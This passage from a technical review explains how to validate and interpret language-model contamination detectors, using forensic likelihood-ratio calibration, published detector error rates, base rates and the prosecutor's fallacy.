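log LR (new) = a + b × log LR (old)

The constant *a* corrects a shift and the multiplier *b* corrects the scale. Logistic regression can estimate both from items of known status, just as it turns raw scores into ratios. For the evaluator who used a shift of 1, the correct values are *a* = 0.115 and *b* = 0.36. They lower the suspect question's log ratio from 2.59 to 1.05, which brings its ratio from 13 back to 2.9.

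Recalibration can have a large effect. In an artificial example from Morrison and colleagues, it reduces a system's Cllr from 1.068 to 0.698. The ranking and the AUC stay the same as long as *b* is positive.

The items used to fit the line must differ from those used to judge the result. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) fits such a line on separate development data. It uses the pool-adjacent-violators result on the test data only as a reference for the best achievable score.

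### What counts as good enough

Forensic scientists disagree about how low a method's Cllr must be to pass validation. Morrison and colleagues argue that 1 is the only logically justified threshold, because any method with a Cllr below 1 provides useful information on average. Even likelihood ratios close to 1 can provide substantial support when combined across independent evidence. *Likelihood ratio data to report the validation of a forensic fingerprint evaluation* (Ramos, Haraksim and Meuwly, 2016) leaves the criterion to each laboratory and mentions 0.2 as a possible value.

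*An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated systems and found no clear pattern that would define a good Cllr. In speaker recognition alone, the values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98, and the choice of dataset may have affected them more than the choice of method.

For contamination, a Cllr threshold of 1 makes more sense, since a stricter one would reject the running example's detector for being weak even when its ratios are well calibrated. But a method that discriminates very well can exaggerate its ratios considerably and still have a Cllr far below 1, so passing doesn't prove good calibration. Morrison and colleagues therefore also require practitioners to examine the Tippett plot, and advise them to stop if either the Cllr or the plot shows that the ratios are miscalibrated.

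Testing a weak detector also takes many questions. An evaluator would need about 370 seen and 370 unseen questions, all independent, to have an 80% chance of showing that a true Cllr of 0.977 is below 1 at the usual 5% significance level.

### A protocol for contamination detectors

*A guideline for the validation of likelihood ratio methods* (Meuwly, Ramos and Haraksim, 2017) proposes a general protocol for comparing traces with their possible sources. In the fingerprint study, Ramos and colleagues follow this protocol using a "validation matrix", a table listing each property tested and its measure, data, pass mark, result and decision. The laboratory should set the pass marks openly and make them hard to change once validation has begun.

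That study also shows that a method can perform worse on real data than on the data used to develop it. The group developed its method on simulated marks from 26 people and tested it on 58 marks from real cases. The Cllr was 0.14 on the simulated marks and 0.165 on the real ones. The method passed because the threshold of 0.16 applied to the simulated marks. An evaluator of language models should apply the threshold to the test data that most resembles the audit data.

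Adapted to contamination, the protocol looks like this:

1. Write down the two hypotheses, the population of questions, the detector's settings and the pass marks.
2. Choose models with open training data that resemble the audited model, and search that data to label items as seen or unseen.
3. Check that a text-only classifier can't separate the two pools.
4. Divide the items into three sets, keeping everything from one source document together.
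5. Fit the two score curves on one set and the recalibration line on another. Then change nothing more.
6. Run the whole method once on the remaining set, and report the Tippett plot, the Cllr with its two parts and the rates of misleading evidence.
7. Apply the method to the audited model only if it passes, and check that the resulting ratio lies within the range of the test ratios.

The labels need care because a labeling error looks like a detector error. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) searched the whole published training set of Olmo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, for every sentence of a text collection, and counted a document as seen if it had at least 100 matches. A benchmark question has too few sentences for that rule. A safer approach is to count a question as seen if most of its text appears in one place, count it as unseen if searches by wording and by meaning both find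 nothing, and leave out the rest.

Grouping by source document corresponds to the rule in voice comparison that no speaker may appear in both the training and the test recordings. Morrison and colleagues warn that breaking this rule makes the results too optimistic. A reading benchmark such as SQuAD has several questions about the same passage. If two of them end up in different sets, the test partly measures how well the method handles a passage from the training set. Ideally, the test set should also come from a model that was not used to fit the curves, because the audited model was not used to fit them.

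### Matching the audited model

The open model should have similar conditions to the audited one in at least three respects.

Larger models tend to memorise more, so results from a small model may understate the effect of exposure. *Hubble* (2025) presents open models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on up to 500 billion tokens. This is about a thirtieth of the 15 trillion used for Llama 3, a commercial model from 2024.

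Evaluators usually audit chat models, and post-training changes the probabilities that a model assigns to text, so they should validate the detector on the post-trained version of an open model. The post-training data may also provide items that the model has seen. According to Zarzecki and colleagues, Olmo 2's post-training data included the mathematics datasets GSM8K and Competition Math.

The number of times a model saw an item can matter a great deal, as LiRA's AUC rose sharply with repeated passes. Timing may matter too. *Olmo 3* (2025) concentrated its removal of benchmark items on the later stages of training, citing evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end. Items from the start of pretraining may therefore be a poor guide to items in a post-training set.

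The evaluator rarely knows how many times the audited model would have seen an item, so the validation should cover several exposure counts. For example, one exposure might produce a shift of 0.36 and ten exposures a shift of 1. The suspect question would then have a ratio of 2.9 assuming one exposure and 13 assuming ten. The evaluator can report both ratios, or average them, weighting each by the probability of that number of exposures given that the model saw the item at all. If one and ten exposures are equally likely, the average is about 8. In the running example, the shift is known to be 0.36, so the ratio stays at 2.9.

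### When no open model is similar enough

When no existing validation matches the case, Morrison and colleagues say practitioners can collect suitable data and run a new validation, or interpolate or extrapolate from several existing ones and explain how. If neither is possible, practitioners should not calculate a likelihood ratio.

If the audited model's weights are public but its training data is not, an evaluator can train a copy further on newly written questions and measure the resulting shift directly. This procedure preserves the model's size and architecture, but it does not reproduce the long training that would have followed an early exposure.

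Extrapolation means validating the detector on open models of several sizes and extending the trend to larger models. If the shift were 0.2 at 1 billion parameters and 0.3 at 8 billion, a larger model would probably have a larger shift, but nobody could say whether it was 0.4 or 1. A good Cllr on the open models wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) makes the related point that validation data has the same limitations as calibration data. If both come from small open models, the test can't show how a frontier model differs.

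An auditor can do part of the check on the audited model itself, using questions it can't have seen. Correct ratios average 1 among unseen items, so an average of 3 would show that something is wrong with the unseen curve. This test can't detect an error in the seen curve. If the unseen curve is right, the average over unseen items equals the total area under the seen curve, which is 1 whatever that curve's shape or position, so the ratios based on the wrong shift of 1 would pass.

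For a closed frontier model, the evaluator can therefore often validate only the false-positive side and has to guess at the rest. If open models provide a reasonable range for the shift, a rough ratio is defensible. The Forensic Science Regulator recommends giving only the order of magnitude when data is limited, and considers a ratio above 1,000 from a single observation unlikely without a relevant, high-quality dataset. If even a rough range would be guesswork, the evaluator should not attach a likelihood ratio to the score, though the score can still be a reason to investigate further.

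### What zero false positives can show

Validation is even harder for tests that give one verdict on a whole benchmark, because each trial requires a complete benchmark known to be either in the training data or absent from it. Suppose such a test flags 75% of seen benchmarks and none of 16 unseen ones. Dividing 75% by 0% gives an infinite likelihood ratio, but 16 trials can't show that the false-positive rate is zero.

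If the true rate is *f* and the trials are independent, the chance of no false positives in *n* trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)¹⁶ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17%

A test that wrongly flags one unseen benchmark in six would still have a 5% chance of a perfect record. The trials have therefore demonstrated a ratio of only 0.75 / 0.17, or about 4. More trials would help, but slowly:

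| Unseen trials, none flagged | Upper limit on false-positive rate | Ratio if the test flags 75% of seen sets |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 4 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 25 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 75 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 250 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 750 |

The figure of 4 is a cautious lower limit, not a best estimate. If every false-positive rate was equally plausible beforehand, the expected rate after 16 clean trials would be 1 in 18, which gives a ratio of about 13. An evaluator can report 13 as an estimate if they also report the prior assumption and the lower figure. The lower figure is fairer when the result will be used to support an accusation.

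Even 4 may be too high, because the 75% is also uncertain. If it came from 12 detections in 16 seen benchmarks, the 95% lower limit is about 52%, and combining the two limits gives a ratio of 3. The calculation also assumes independent trials, but 16 benchmarks tested on the same model are all affected by that model's quirks. If they also share a pool of comparison questions, one badly chosen pool could keep the test from flagging any of them.

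## How existing detectors perform when the training data is known

Zarzecki and colleagues tested dataset inference, which checks whether a suspect set of texts scores higher on average than an unseen set. They used Pythia models of four sizes and four parts of the Pile. The method flagged 12 of the 16 sets that the models had trained on and none of the 16 that they hadn't. With only 16 unseen sets, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 17% (the 95% upper bound). Dividing the 75% detection rate by that bound gives a flag a demonstrated likelihood ratio of about 4.

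One audit tested three methods on 25 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In each case, a method had to decide whether a model had trained on one split of a dataset, such as a benchmark's training questions or its test questions. The methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. But the models hadn't trained on the split in 220 of the cases, so always answering "unseen" would have been right 66% of the time.

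A detector's accuracy depends on what share of the test cases the model saw during training, so it can't be carried over to a new case. The likelihood ratios implied by the detector's flag rates on seen and unseen cases are more useful.

### Dataset inference on a benchmark's own splits

An evaluator without private questions can compare against another split of the same benchmark. Zarzecki and colleagues tried this on three sizes of Olmo 2. Olmo 2's developers had included the training split of GSM8K in post-training, but not the test split. They had also left out both splits of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic.

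| Split | Status | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, training | Seen | 3 of 3 |
| GSM8K, test | Unseen | 0 of 3 |
| MMLU, training | Unseen | 3 of 3 |
| MMLU, test | Unseen | 0 of 3 |
| DROP, training | Unseen | 3 of 3 |
| DROP, test | Unseen | 0 of 3 |

The method flagged all 3 seen splits and 6 of the 15 unseen ones, a ratio of flag rates of 1.00 / 0.40 = 2.5. This is slightly lower than the suspect question's ratio of 2.9, which came from a single score.

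Even a ratio of 2.5 is probably too high, because the method flagged every training split, whether or not the model had seen it, and no test splits. Among training splits alone, the ratio is 1. The table also includes no test split that a model had seen, which is the case evaluators usually want to know about.

The 18 results are also a small sample, and they are far from independent. The three models come from one family and share much of their training data, so the table is closer to six observations, only one of them of a seen split. Even if all 18 results were independent, the 95% limits would allow a true-positive rate as low as 37% and a false-positive rate as high as 64%, for a ratio of about 0.6.

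Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the false positives arose because a benchmark's training and test questions can differ in difficulty, style or construction. Some of the labels could also be wrong, because they reflect only what the developers deliberately used in post-training. Olmo 2's pretraining data includes DCLM-baseline, the web corpus in which the *Infini-gram mini* search found more than a quarter of the sampled MMLU questions.

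In a family of 11 Polish models, dataset inference flagged the training split of one alignment dataset for every model, although eight had not trained on it. With seven medical models, it produced no false positives but missed the training split of MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical licensing questions, every time.

Across the whole audit, dataset inference flagged 23 of 48 seen splits (48%) and 14 of 96 unseen ones (15%). These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 for a flag and 0.61 for no flag. These figures average over very different situations, so they are only a rough guide to any new case.

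Zarzecki and colleagues also tested commercial open-weight models whose training data is undisclosed. Dataset inference flagged every family on the GSM8K training split except Google's Gemma 3, which also scored lower on another method. The researchers infer that Gemma 3 was probably not trained on that split. The dataset inference results support this only weakly, because each missing flag multiplies the odds of training by 0.61, and the three Gemma 3 models are closely related, so their results are not fully independent.

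### Too little text for Post-Hoc Dataset Inference

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a language model on part of the suspect data, uses it to write new endings for suspect texts, and compares these with the real endings, so a mismatch between splits can't bias the result. It flags a dataset only if a classifier distinguishes real from generated endings better with the text and the suspect model's detector scores than with the text alone. In principle, this works even when the generated endings are clumsy.

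In practice, the generator's endings can be clumsy enough to make the test fail. Zarzecki and colleagues gave the generator 2,000 texts from each part of the Pile, about as many as a benchmark would provide. For web pages, the text-only classifier already had an AUC of 0.88, and adding the scores raised it only to 0.90. The method flagged none of the 16 seen sets and 4 of the 16 unseen ones.

They repeated the test with endings from a generator trained on nearly all of the text in each part. The text-only AUC fell to about 0.55, and the method flagged 7 of 16 seen sets (44%) and no unseen ones. Dividing that 44% by the 17% upper limit on the false-positive rate gives a ratio of about 2.6. The idea is therefore sound, but benchmarks are too small for it. GSM8K's test split, with about 1,300 questions, was too small to run the method on, and the benchmark in the running example has only 500.

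### What a high CoDeC score means

The third method, Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), needs no comparison set. It measures whether an example from a dataset helps the model predict another item from the same dataset:

1. Compute the average log-likelihood of an item on its own.
2. Put another item from the dataset in front of it and compute the average again.
3. Repeat this for every item. The CoDeC score is the share of items whose log-likelihood fell.

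Adding an example from an unfamiliar dataset to the prompt usually helps a model predict another item, because it shows the format, vocabulary and style. A model that trained on the dataset already knows these things, and the extra text can disrupt its recall of the memorised item. The score is the percentage of items whose log-likelihood falls when the example is added, so a fall for 860 of 1,000 items gives 86%. A score above 80% is a warning sign of contamination.

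The method's developers report an almost perfect record. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, tested it on 13 models with known training data. CoDeC separated datasets in the training data from datasets published after the training cut-off with an AUC of 0.999. Average loss managed 0.757 and Min-K% 0.785. (These AUCs treat a whole dataset as one case, so they aren't comparable with those for single questions.)

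Zarzecki and colleagues got a very different result with CoDeC. On the Pythia models, every split scored above 80%, whether seen or unseen, so CoDeC flagged both kinds at the same rate, a ratio of 1. Web pages scored 86% to 88% on the training split and 84% to 86% on the test split. On Olmo 2, CoDeC flagged 1 of 3 seen splits and 4 of 15 unseen ones. That is a ratio of 1.25, but there are too few results to distinguish it from 1.

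Both results can be right because the two groups used different unseen data. Zawalski and colleagues compared datasets the model was trained on with newer datasets from other sources, while Zarzecki and colleagues compared two halves of the same dataset, which share a format, a style and often a subject. CoDeC appears to measure how familiar a model is with a kind of text, not whether it was trained on particular items.

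Zawalski and colleagues' own results are good evidence for this reading. When they trained a model on some MMLU questions, its scores also became very high on MMLU questions it had not seen. They also followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model through its training. The scores for its training datasets rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then stayed roughly level until step 477,000. At step 10,000, the model had completed only about 2% of its training, so it could not yet have seen most of the items on which it scored high.

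They present this sensitivity to related data as an advantage because it can reveal training on reworded or synthetic versions of a benchmark, but they acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that the dataset was in the training data. This is a serious limitation in the running example, because the unseen hypothesis allows the model to have trained on similar questions that other people wrote independently, and those could also raise the CoDeC score.

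Low scores are also hard to interpret. All three Olmo 2 models trained on GSM8K's training split, but their CoDeC scores on it were 86% for the smallest, 56% for the middle one and 17% for the largest. Zawalski and colleagues found that the largest models they tested generally had very low scores, and took this as a sign that large models generalise instead of memorising. The Olmo 2 results suggest that CoDeC may instead miss exposure in larger models.

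### Single questions after post-training

An evaluator with one suspect question has to rely on detectors that score individual items. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) report the newest large test of these detectors in *WildTrace*. They put the 7-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3 through three stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million questions with model answers, preference training on 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on 170,000 prompts. At each stage, for each of four kinds of task, they compared 250 held-out examples with 250 that the model trained on. Text-only classifiers could barely tell the two groups apart.

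They tested 13 detectors, and Min-K%++ had the highest average AUC, at 0.558. Its results varied widely between stages:

| Stage of training | Mathematics | Code | Following instructions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.758 |
| Preference training | 0.504 | 0.543 | 0.473 | 0.544 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.545 | 0.462 | 0.508 | 0.491 |

With 250 examples in each group, the margin of error is about ±0.05, so the last two rows are consistent with guessing. Because each row covers examples from only one training stage, the table doesn't show whether later stages make examples from the fine-tuning stage harder to detect.

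The AUC for mathematics after fine-tuning is nearly the same as the 0.60 of the running example's detector. If the scores of seen and unseen questions follow normal curves of equal width, a question that scores above 99.9% of unseen ones would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.9 at an AUC of 0.602 and about 13 at 0.758.

The six detectors that instead score an answer generated by the model had average AUCs between 0.493 and 0.500, no better than chance. This is a problem for evaluators of commercial models that return only text, although most of these detectors also need the probabilities of the generated tokens.

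### Single texts from pretraining

Detection is even harder for texts that a model saw once in pretraining. Wang and colleagues tested six detectors on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and five on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, using their matched texts from before and after a training checkpoint. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.521, and none of the Pythia results was significantly better than guessing.

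At a false-positive rate of 1%, the reported true-positive rates were between 0.6% and 2.5%, so a flag has a likelihood ratio between 0.6 and 2.5. MoPe, which perturbs the model's weights, had a rate of 2.5% on the smallest Pythia model and 0.6% on the largest. Most of the spread in the reported rates is probably chance, because 1% of 1,000 unseen texts is only ten texts, and a likelihood ratio of 1 is a fair summary of the results.

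*TDDBench* (Zhu, Yang and Lian, 2025) compared 21 detectors, mostly on classifiers for images, tables and short texts. Most AUCs were between 0.5 and 0.6. Detectors that train reference models for comparison did better. On a classifier of film reviews, the best of these reached 0.773, against 0.582 for a detector that used only the model's loss. The AUC fell to about 0.6 when the reference models had a different architecture from the model under investigation, so this advantage depended on knowing what kind of model it was.

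Zhu and colleagues also found that detectors did better on larger Pythia models. Their test used WikiMIA, whose seen and unseen pages differ in date, so it doesn't show how well the detectors identify exposure.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five detectors on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. No kind of text except GitHub code gave an AUC above 0.6. They attributed these weak results to the models making only about one pass through huge training sets, and to overlap between seen and unseen text. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in an unseen Wikipedia article also occurred in the training data.

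Their most useful result for an evaluator is that comparison items newer than the training data can make a detector's false-positive rate look too low. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of Wikipedia articles written after the training data, then applied it to unseen texts from the Pile, where the false-positive rate was between 7.5% and 10.3%. If a detector flagged 10% of seen articles, an evaluator who relied on the newer articles would report that it flags seen articles 10 times as often as unseen ones, when the correct ratio is close to 1. Even when the comparison items were research papers posted in August 2020, just after the Pile's papers end, the false-positive rate was 3.2% to 4.5% instead of 1%.

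### Completing a question from its opening

Another test gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it reproduces the rest. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this flags questions that a model can't have seen. The unseen questions were 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 rounds of AIME, an American mathematics competition. (Three of the seven models may have seen the 2025 problems, but the 2026 ones are newer than all seven.)

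No model completed a problem word for word when given 40% or 60% of it. Models given 80% did so in 8.6% of cases, because many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which any competent model can guess. A looser rule that accepts a close match flagged 2.1% of cases even when the models received 60%.

The absence of false positives at 60% is encouraging, but the test covered only 60 different problems. For 60 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is about 5%. Even if every seen question were flagged, this result could not show that a flag is more than about 20 times as likely for a seen question as for an unseen one.

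The true-positive rate is unknown because Anand had no questions that the models were known to have seen. The closest substitute was Olmo 3, whose predecessor's training data is searchable. Under the looser rule, the test flagged 1 of 28 problems that appeared in a web corpus, which was part of that data, and 16 of 163 that appeared in none of the data. These are not true error rates, because Olmo 3's developers removed some benchmark problems from its later training. But they suggest that the flags depended more on how predictable a problem's ending was than on whether the model had seen the problem.

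Anand addresses this by checking whether models from other families also complete the same question. If they do, the ending was probably predictable. This check reduced the share of flagged problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 22.6% to 11.4% for one Qwen2.5 model and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo 3.

Comparing models can also create false signals. In their audit of medical image benchmarks, Xu and colleagues compared each model's Min-K%++ scores with the median of the other models' scores. Several models appeared contaminated, but so did BLIP-2, one of the controls. One model had unusually low scores on everything, which pulled the median down and made the others look contaminated. Any such comparison should therefore include at least one model that can't have seen the benchmark.

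### Model size, repetition and rewording

Detectors usually do better on larger models. Duan and colleagues tested a detector that compares the model's loss with a reference model's. On Wikipedia text, its AUC rose from 0.515 for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to 0.579 for one with 12 billion. Commercial models are probably larger, but they also train on far more data. Duan and colleagues found that detection peaked early in a training run and then declined as the model saw more text, so an evaluator can't assume from size alone that detectors will do better on commercial models.

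Repetition has a clearer effect on detection. The group also tested 2.8-billion-parameter models that all trained on the same total amount of text, but with between one and 14 passes through a smaller set. The AUC rose roughly linearly with the number of passes. Consistent with this, removing duplicates from the training data made detection harder.

For rewording, the best measurements are the ones that Shihab and colleagues made by training a small Pythia model on SQuAD items in different forms. If scores follow normal curves of equal width, the shifts they found imply these ratios for a question that scores above 99.9% of unseen ones:

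| What the model trained on | Shift, in standard deviations | AUC | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 | 0.76 | 14 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 | 0.69 | 6.8 |
| Same words, shuffled | 0.44 | 0.62 | 3.5 |
| Answer only | −0.01 | 0.50 | 1 |

The order was the same in all five repetitions of the experiment. The sizes are less certain, because only 138 of the 200 paraphrases passed the group's quality checks, so the paraphrase condition involved less exposure than the exact one. Four copies of each item in a short training run are also probably easier to detect than one appearance in a web crawl.

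The answer-only result also shows why the experiment needed a control model. Items whose answers the model had trained on scored 0.19 standard deviations higher than the held-out items. But the control model, which had not trained on the answers, showed the same gap, so the gap came from the items themselves.

Duan and colleagues changed a few words in texts that a model had trained on and scored the altered versions. The detectors classified these as unseen, often more confidently than they did texts that really were unseen. An odd word choice makes any text less predictable, which can outweigh a faint memory of the original. This is consistent with the effect of paraphrases in the table, because Shihab and colleagues scored the original wording after training on the paraphrase. An evaluator should therefore test the published wording even when the model may have trained on a reworded copy.

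Finally, further training after the exposure can weaken the signals, and Anand advises treating a negative result as weak evidence for this reason.

### Likelihood ratios that the measurements support

For methods with a yes-or-no result, the ratios below are calculated from the measured flag rates. Where the measured false-positive rate is zero, its 95% upper limit is used instead. Ratios marked "modelled" are for a score higher than 99.9% of unseen questions' scores, and assume that seen and unseen scores follow normal curves of equal width. Nobody has measured how often seen questions score that high. Before reporting a graded ratio, an evaluator would still have to check its calibration, for example with the Cllr.

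| Method | Access needed | What it tests | Measured error rates | Ratio for a flag or high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference, closely matched unseen set | Token probabilities | Training on a set of texts | Flagged 12 of 16 seen, 0 of 16 unseen | About 4 |
| Dataset inference, another split of the benchmark | Token probabilities | Same | Flagged 3 of 3 seen, 6 of 15 unseen | 2.5, or 1 among training splits |
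| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, 2,000 texts | Token probabilities | Same | Flagged 0 of 16 seen, 4 of 16 unseen | None |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, far more text | Token probabilities | Same | Flagged 7 of 16 seen, 0 of 16 unseen | About 2.6 |
| CoDeC, two splits of one dataset | Token probabilities | Training on one split and not the other | Flagged 16 of 16 seen, 16 of 16 unseen | 1 |
| CoDeC, unrelated datasets | Token probabilities | Familiarity with a kind of text | AUC of 0.999 across datasets | None from an AUC alone |
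| Single-item scores, text seen about once in pretraining | Token probabilities (weights for MoPe) | Training on one text | 0.6% to 2.5% of seen texts flagged at 1% false positives | About 1 |
| Min-K%++, examples from fine-tuning | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary | Training on one example | AUC of 0.60 to 0.76 | 2.9 to 13, modelled |
| Exact completion from 60% of a question | Generated text | Recall of one question's wording | No false positives on 60 problems; true-positive rate not measured | Not measured; at most 20 |

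## Setting the base rate and avoiding the prosecutor's fallacy

The evaluator needs a base rate to turn any of these likelihood ratios into a probability that a model saw a question. People who leave it out tend to make one of two opposite mistakes.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, describe an experienced prosecutor who calculated the probability of guilt by subtracting the frequency of a matching trait from one. If the defendant and the culprit shared a blood type found in 10% of people, the prosecutor would conclude that the defendant was 90% likely to be guilty. They named this error the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability that an innocent person would match with the probability that a person who matches is innocent.

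Their counterexample is a man with a briefcase. Suppose all lawyers own briefcases, and so does one in ten people in the general population. The prosecutor's method would make the man 90% likely to be a lawyer. But lawyers are so rare that most people with briefcases have other jobs. The blood match likewise has to be combined with the other evidence. If that evidence put the probability of guilt at 20%, the match would raise it to 71%, not 90%.

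The fallacy spread widely in the case of Sally Clark, whom an English jury convicted in 1999 of murdering her two infant sons. A medical expert squared the frequency of cot death in families like hers, about 1 in 8,500, to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. Some newspapers reported this as the chance that the deaths were accidental. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that the jury had to compare two explanations, cot death and murder, both very rare. *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (Royal Statistical Society, 2002) added that two murders may well be even less likely than two cot deaths.

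If the expert's figure were right and double murders occurred in, say, 1 in 730 million such families, two cot deaths would be ten times as probable as two murders, and Clark would be about 91% likely to be innocent. Statistical Consultants Ltd recounts that a court overturned the convictions in 2003, after it emerged that the prosecution's pathologist had not disclosed laboratory reports suggesting that one of the boys died naturally.

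An evaluator commits the same fallacy by claiming, "Only 1% of unseen items score this high, so it is 99% certain that the model saw this one." To support that conclusion, the evaluator needs the share of high-scoring items that the model saw, which depends on how many items it saw overall as well as on the 1%.

For the suspect question in the running example, this reasoning would give a probability of 99.9%. The correct calculation uses the 2% base rate and the likelihood ratio of 2.9 (2.85 before rounding):

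posterior odds = 1/49 × 2.85 ≈ 0.058

posterior probability = 0.058 / 1.058 ≈ 5.5%

The model probably never saw the question, even though it scored higher than 99.9% of unseen questions.

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) points out that defence lawyers have used the prosecutor's fallacy too. A developer could make the same error by arguing, "This test misses only 5% of contaminated benchmarks and it found nothing, so it is 95% certain that our model is clean." If the benchmark had been copied so widely that the base rate of contamination was 90%, and the test flagged 1% of clean benchmarks, the model would be only about 69% likely to be clean after a negative result.

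### The defence attorney's fallacy

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a match because many other people would also match. Thompson and Schumann heard this argument from a defence lawyer and named it the defence attorney's fallacy. If 1% of people have the culprit's blood type, about 10,000 people in a city of a million have it, so the lawyer argues that the match means nothing. The lawyer overlooks that nearly all of them were never suspects. When other evidence already implicates someone, a match makes their guilt much more probable.

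The strength of a high score as evidence of exposure depends on how often both seen and unseen questions score that high. A developer might consider only the unseen questions and argue that the suspect question's score is worthless because a thousand in every million of them would score as high. The score in the running example is weak evidence, but that is because seen questions rarely score so high either. If every seen question did, the score would have a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and would raise the probability of exposure from 2% to 95%. The developer could make the same argument about that much stronger evidence, since a thousand in every million unseen questions would still score as high.

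Thompson and Schumann tested how readily people make these mistakes. In one experiment, 144 students read about a robbery in which the suspect's hair matched a hair from the robber's mask. Some read that there was a 2% chance of a match if the suspect was innocent, and 22% of them put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%. Others read that 2% of people would match, or 20,000 in a city of a million, and only 4% of them gave that answer. More students in the second group ignored the match (17% against 8%), although the difference could be due to chance.

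In a second experiment, 73 students read both fallacious arguments about a blood type that 1% of people have. The defence argument convinced 69% of them, and the prosecution argument convinced 29%. The match should have raised the probability of guilt from 10% to 92%, but the students' average answer was 28%. An evaluator's readers may therefore ignore the evidence instead of overestimating it.

### The share of flags that are correct

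Suppose an evaluator runs a detector on 1,000 items with a base rate of 2%. The detector flags 10% of seen items and 1% of unseen ones:

| | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | 20 | 2 |
| Unseen | 980 | about 10 |

Only 2 of the 12 flags are correct, or 17%. Researchers call this share the precision or positive predictive value. With a base rate of *b*, it is

share of correct flags = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

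where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. This is Bayes' rule again, with a likelihood ratio of 10 for a flag.

A list that is 17% correct can still be useful because an investigator can look closely at 12 items instead of 1,000, and each is about eight times as likely as a randomly chosen item to have been seen in training. Rezaei and Liu recommend using membership inference to guide the search for further evidence. They argue that it should not be the only evidence in a prosecution, the way a DNA match might be.

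A true-positive rate of 10% is optimistic for a text that the model saw once. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured this rate in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* by repeating the last 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. They used the developers' data in its original order, but replaced a small part of it with new documents. They chose these by coin flip, one from each of 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty. The developers' released model had trained on the same data without the new documents, so comparing the two models isolated the effect of adding them.

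A score based on this comparison had an AUC of 0.767 for documents that were new to the model and added to its training data once. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected only 3.8% of them, while an improved score detected 8.8%, or 31.4% with a separate threshold for each kind of text. At a base rate of 2%, meaning that 2% of the documents tested were in the training data, 7%, 15% and 39% of flags would be correct, respectively.

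No outsider would have such a close comparison model for a commercial system. Without any comparison model, the detectors Banaei and colleagues tested had AUCs within 0.07 of the value for guessing. Repetition helped much more. They inserted some research papers up to 32 times, and the score began to catch most of them somewhere between four and eight copies. A test that catches more than half of seen items at a 1% false-positive rate has a likelihood ratio above 50, so more than half of its flags would be correct even at a base rate of 2%.

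### LiRA at low base rates

This problem often doesn't show up in published tests of detectors because the model saw half of the test items during training. LiRA compares a model with reference models trained with and without an item. Jebreel and colleagues retested it at base rates of 1%, 10% and 50%.

Jebreel and colleagues also set the threshold without needing to know which items the target model had seen. They trained 256 models for each setup, treated each one in turn as the target, and set its threshold using the other 255. Many earlier studies set the threshold using the target model's scores on items whose status was already known. At the strictest setting, that method produced no false positives, so every flag was correct at any base rate, but it requires labels that an outsider doesn't have.

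These are their average results for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures:

| How the model was trained | Intended false-positive rate | Correct flags at a 1% base rate | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard setup from earlier tests | 0.001% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| With more protection against overfitting | 0.001% | 67% | 91% | 98% |
| Same, starting from a pretrained model | 0.001% | 49% | 71% | 91% |
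| Standard setup from earlier tests | 0.1% | 51% | 92% | 99% |
| With more protection against overfitting | 0.1% | 22% | 73% | 95% |
| Same, starting from a pretrained model | 0.1% | 5% | 37% | 84% |

An overfitted model fits its training examples much better than new ones, which makes seen items easy to recognise. In the standard setup, the average loss on new pictures was 71 times the loss on training pictures. The extra protection reduced the ratio to about 2 without lowering accuracy on new pictures. Developers have good reason to train models with this protection, so the other rows are more realistic.

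Part of the decline came from thresholds that did not transfer between models. With the extra protection, a threshold meant to flag 0.001% of unseen pictures flagged 0.033% on average, and the rate varied greatly between models. It also flagged only about 0.2% of seen pictures. The share of correct flags was fairly high in that row because the method flagged very few pictures.

The flagged sets also changed between training runs. The group ran the whole procedure 12 times with the same settings but different random seeds. At the strict threshold, any two runs agreed on about half of the pictures that either flagged. Across all 12 runs, 4,833 pictures were flagged at least once, but only 367 (7.6%) were flagged every time. At the looser threshold, 15.2% were flagged every time. When the group combined runs with four different changes to the training, agreement fell to 2.5%.

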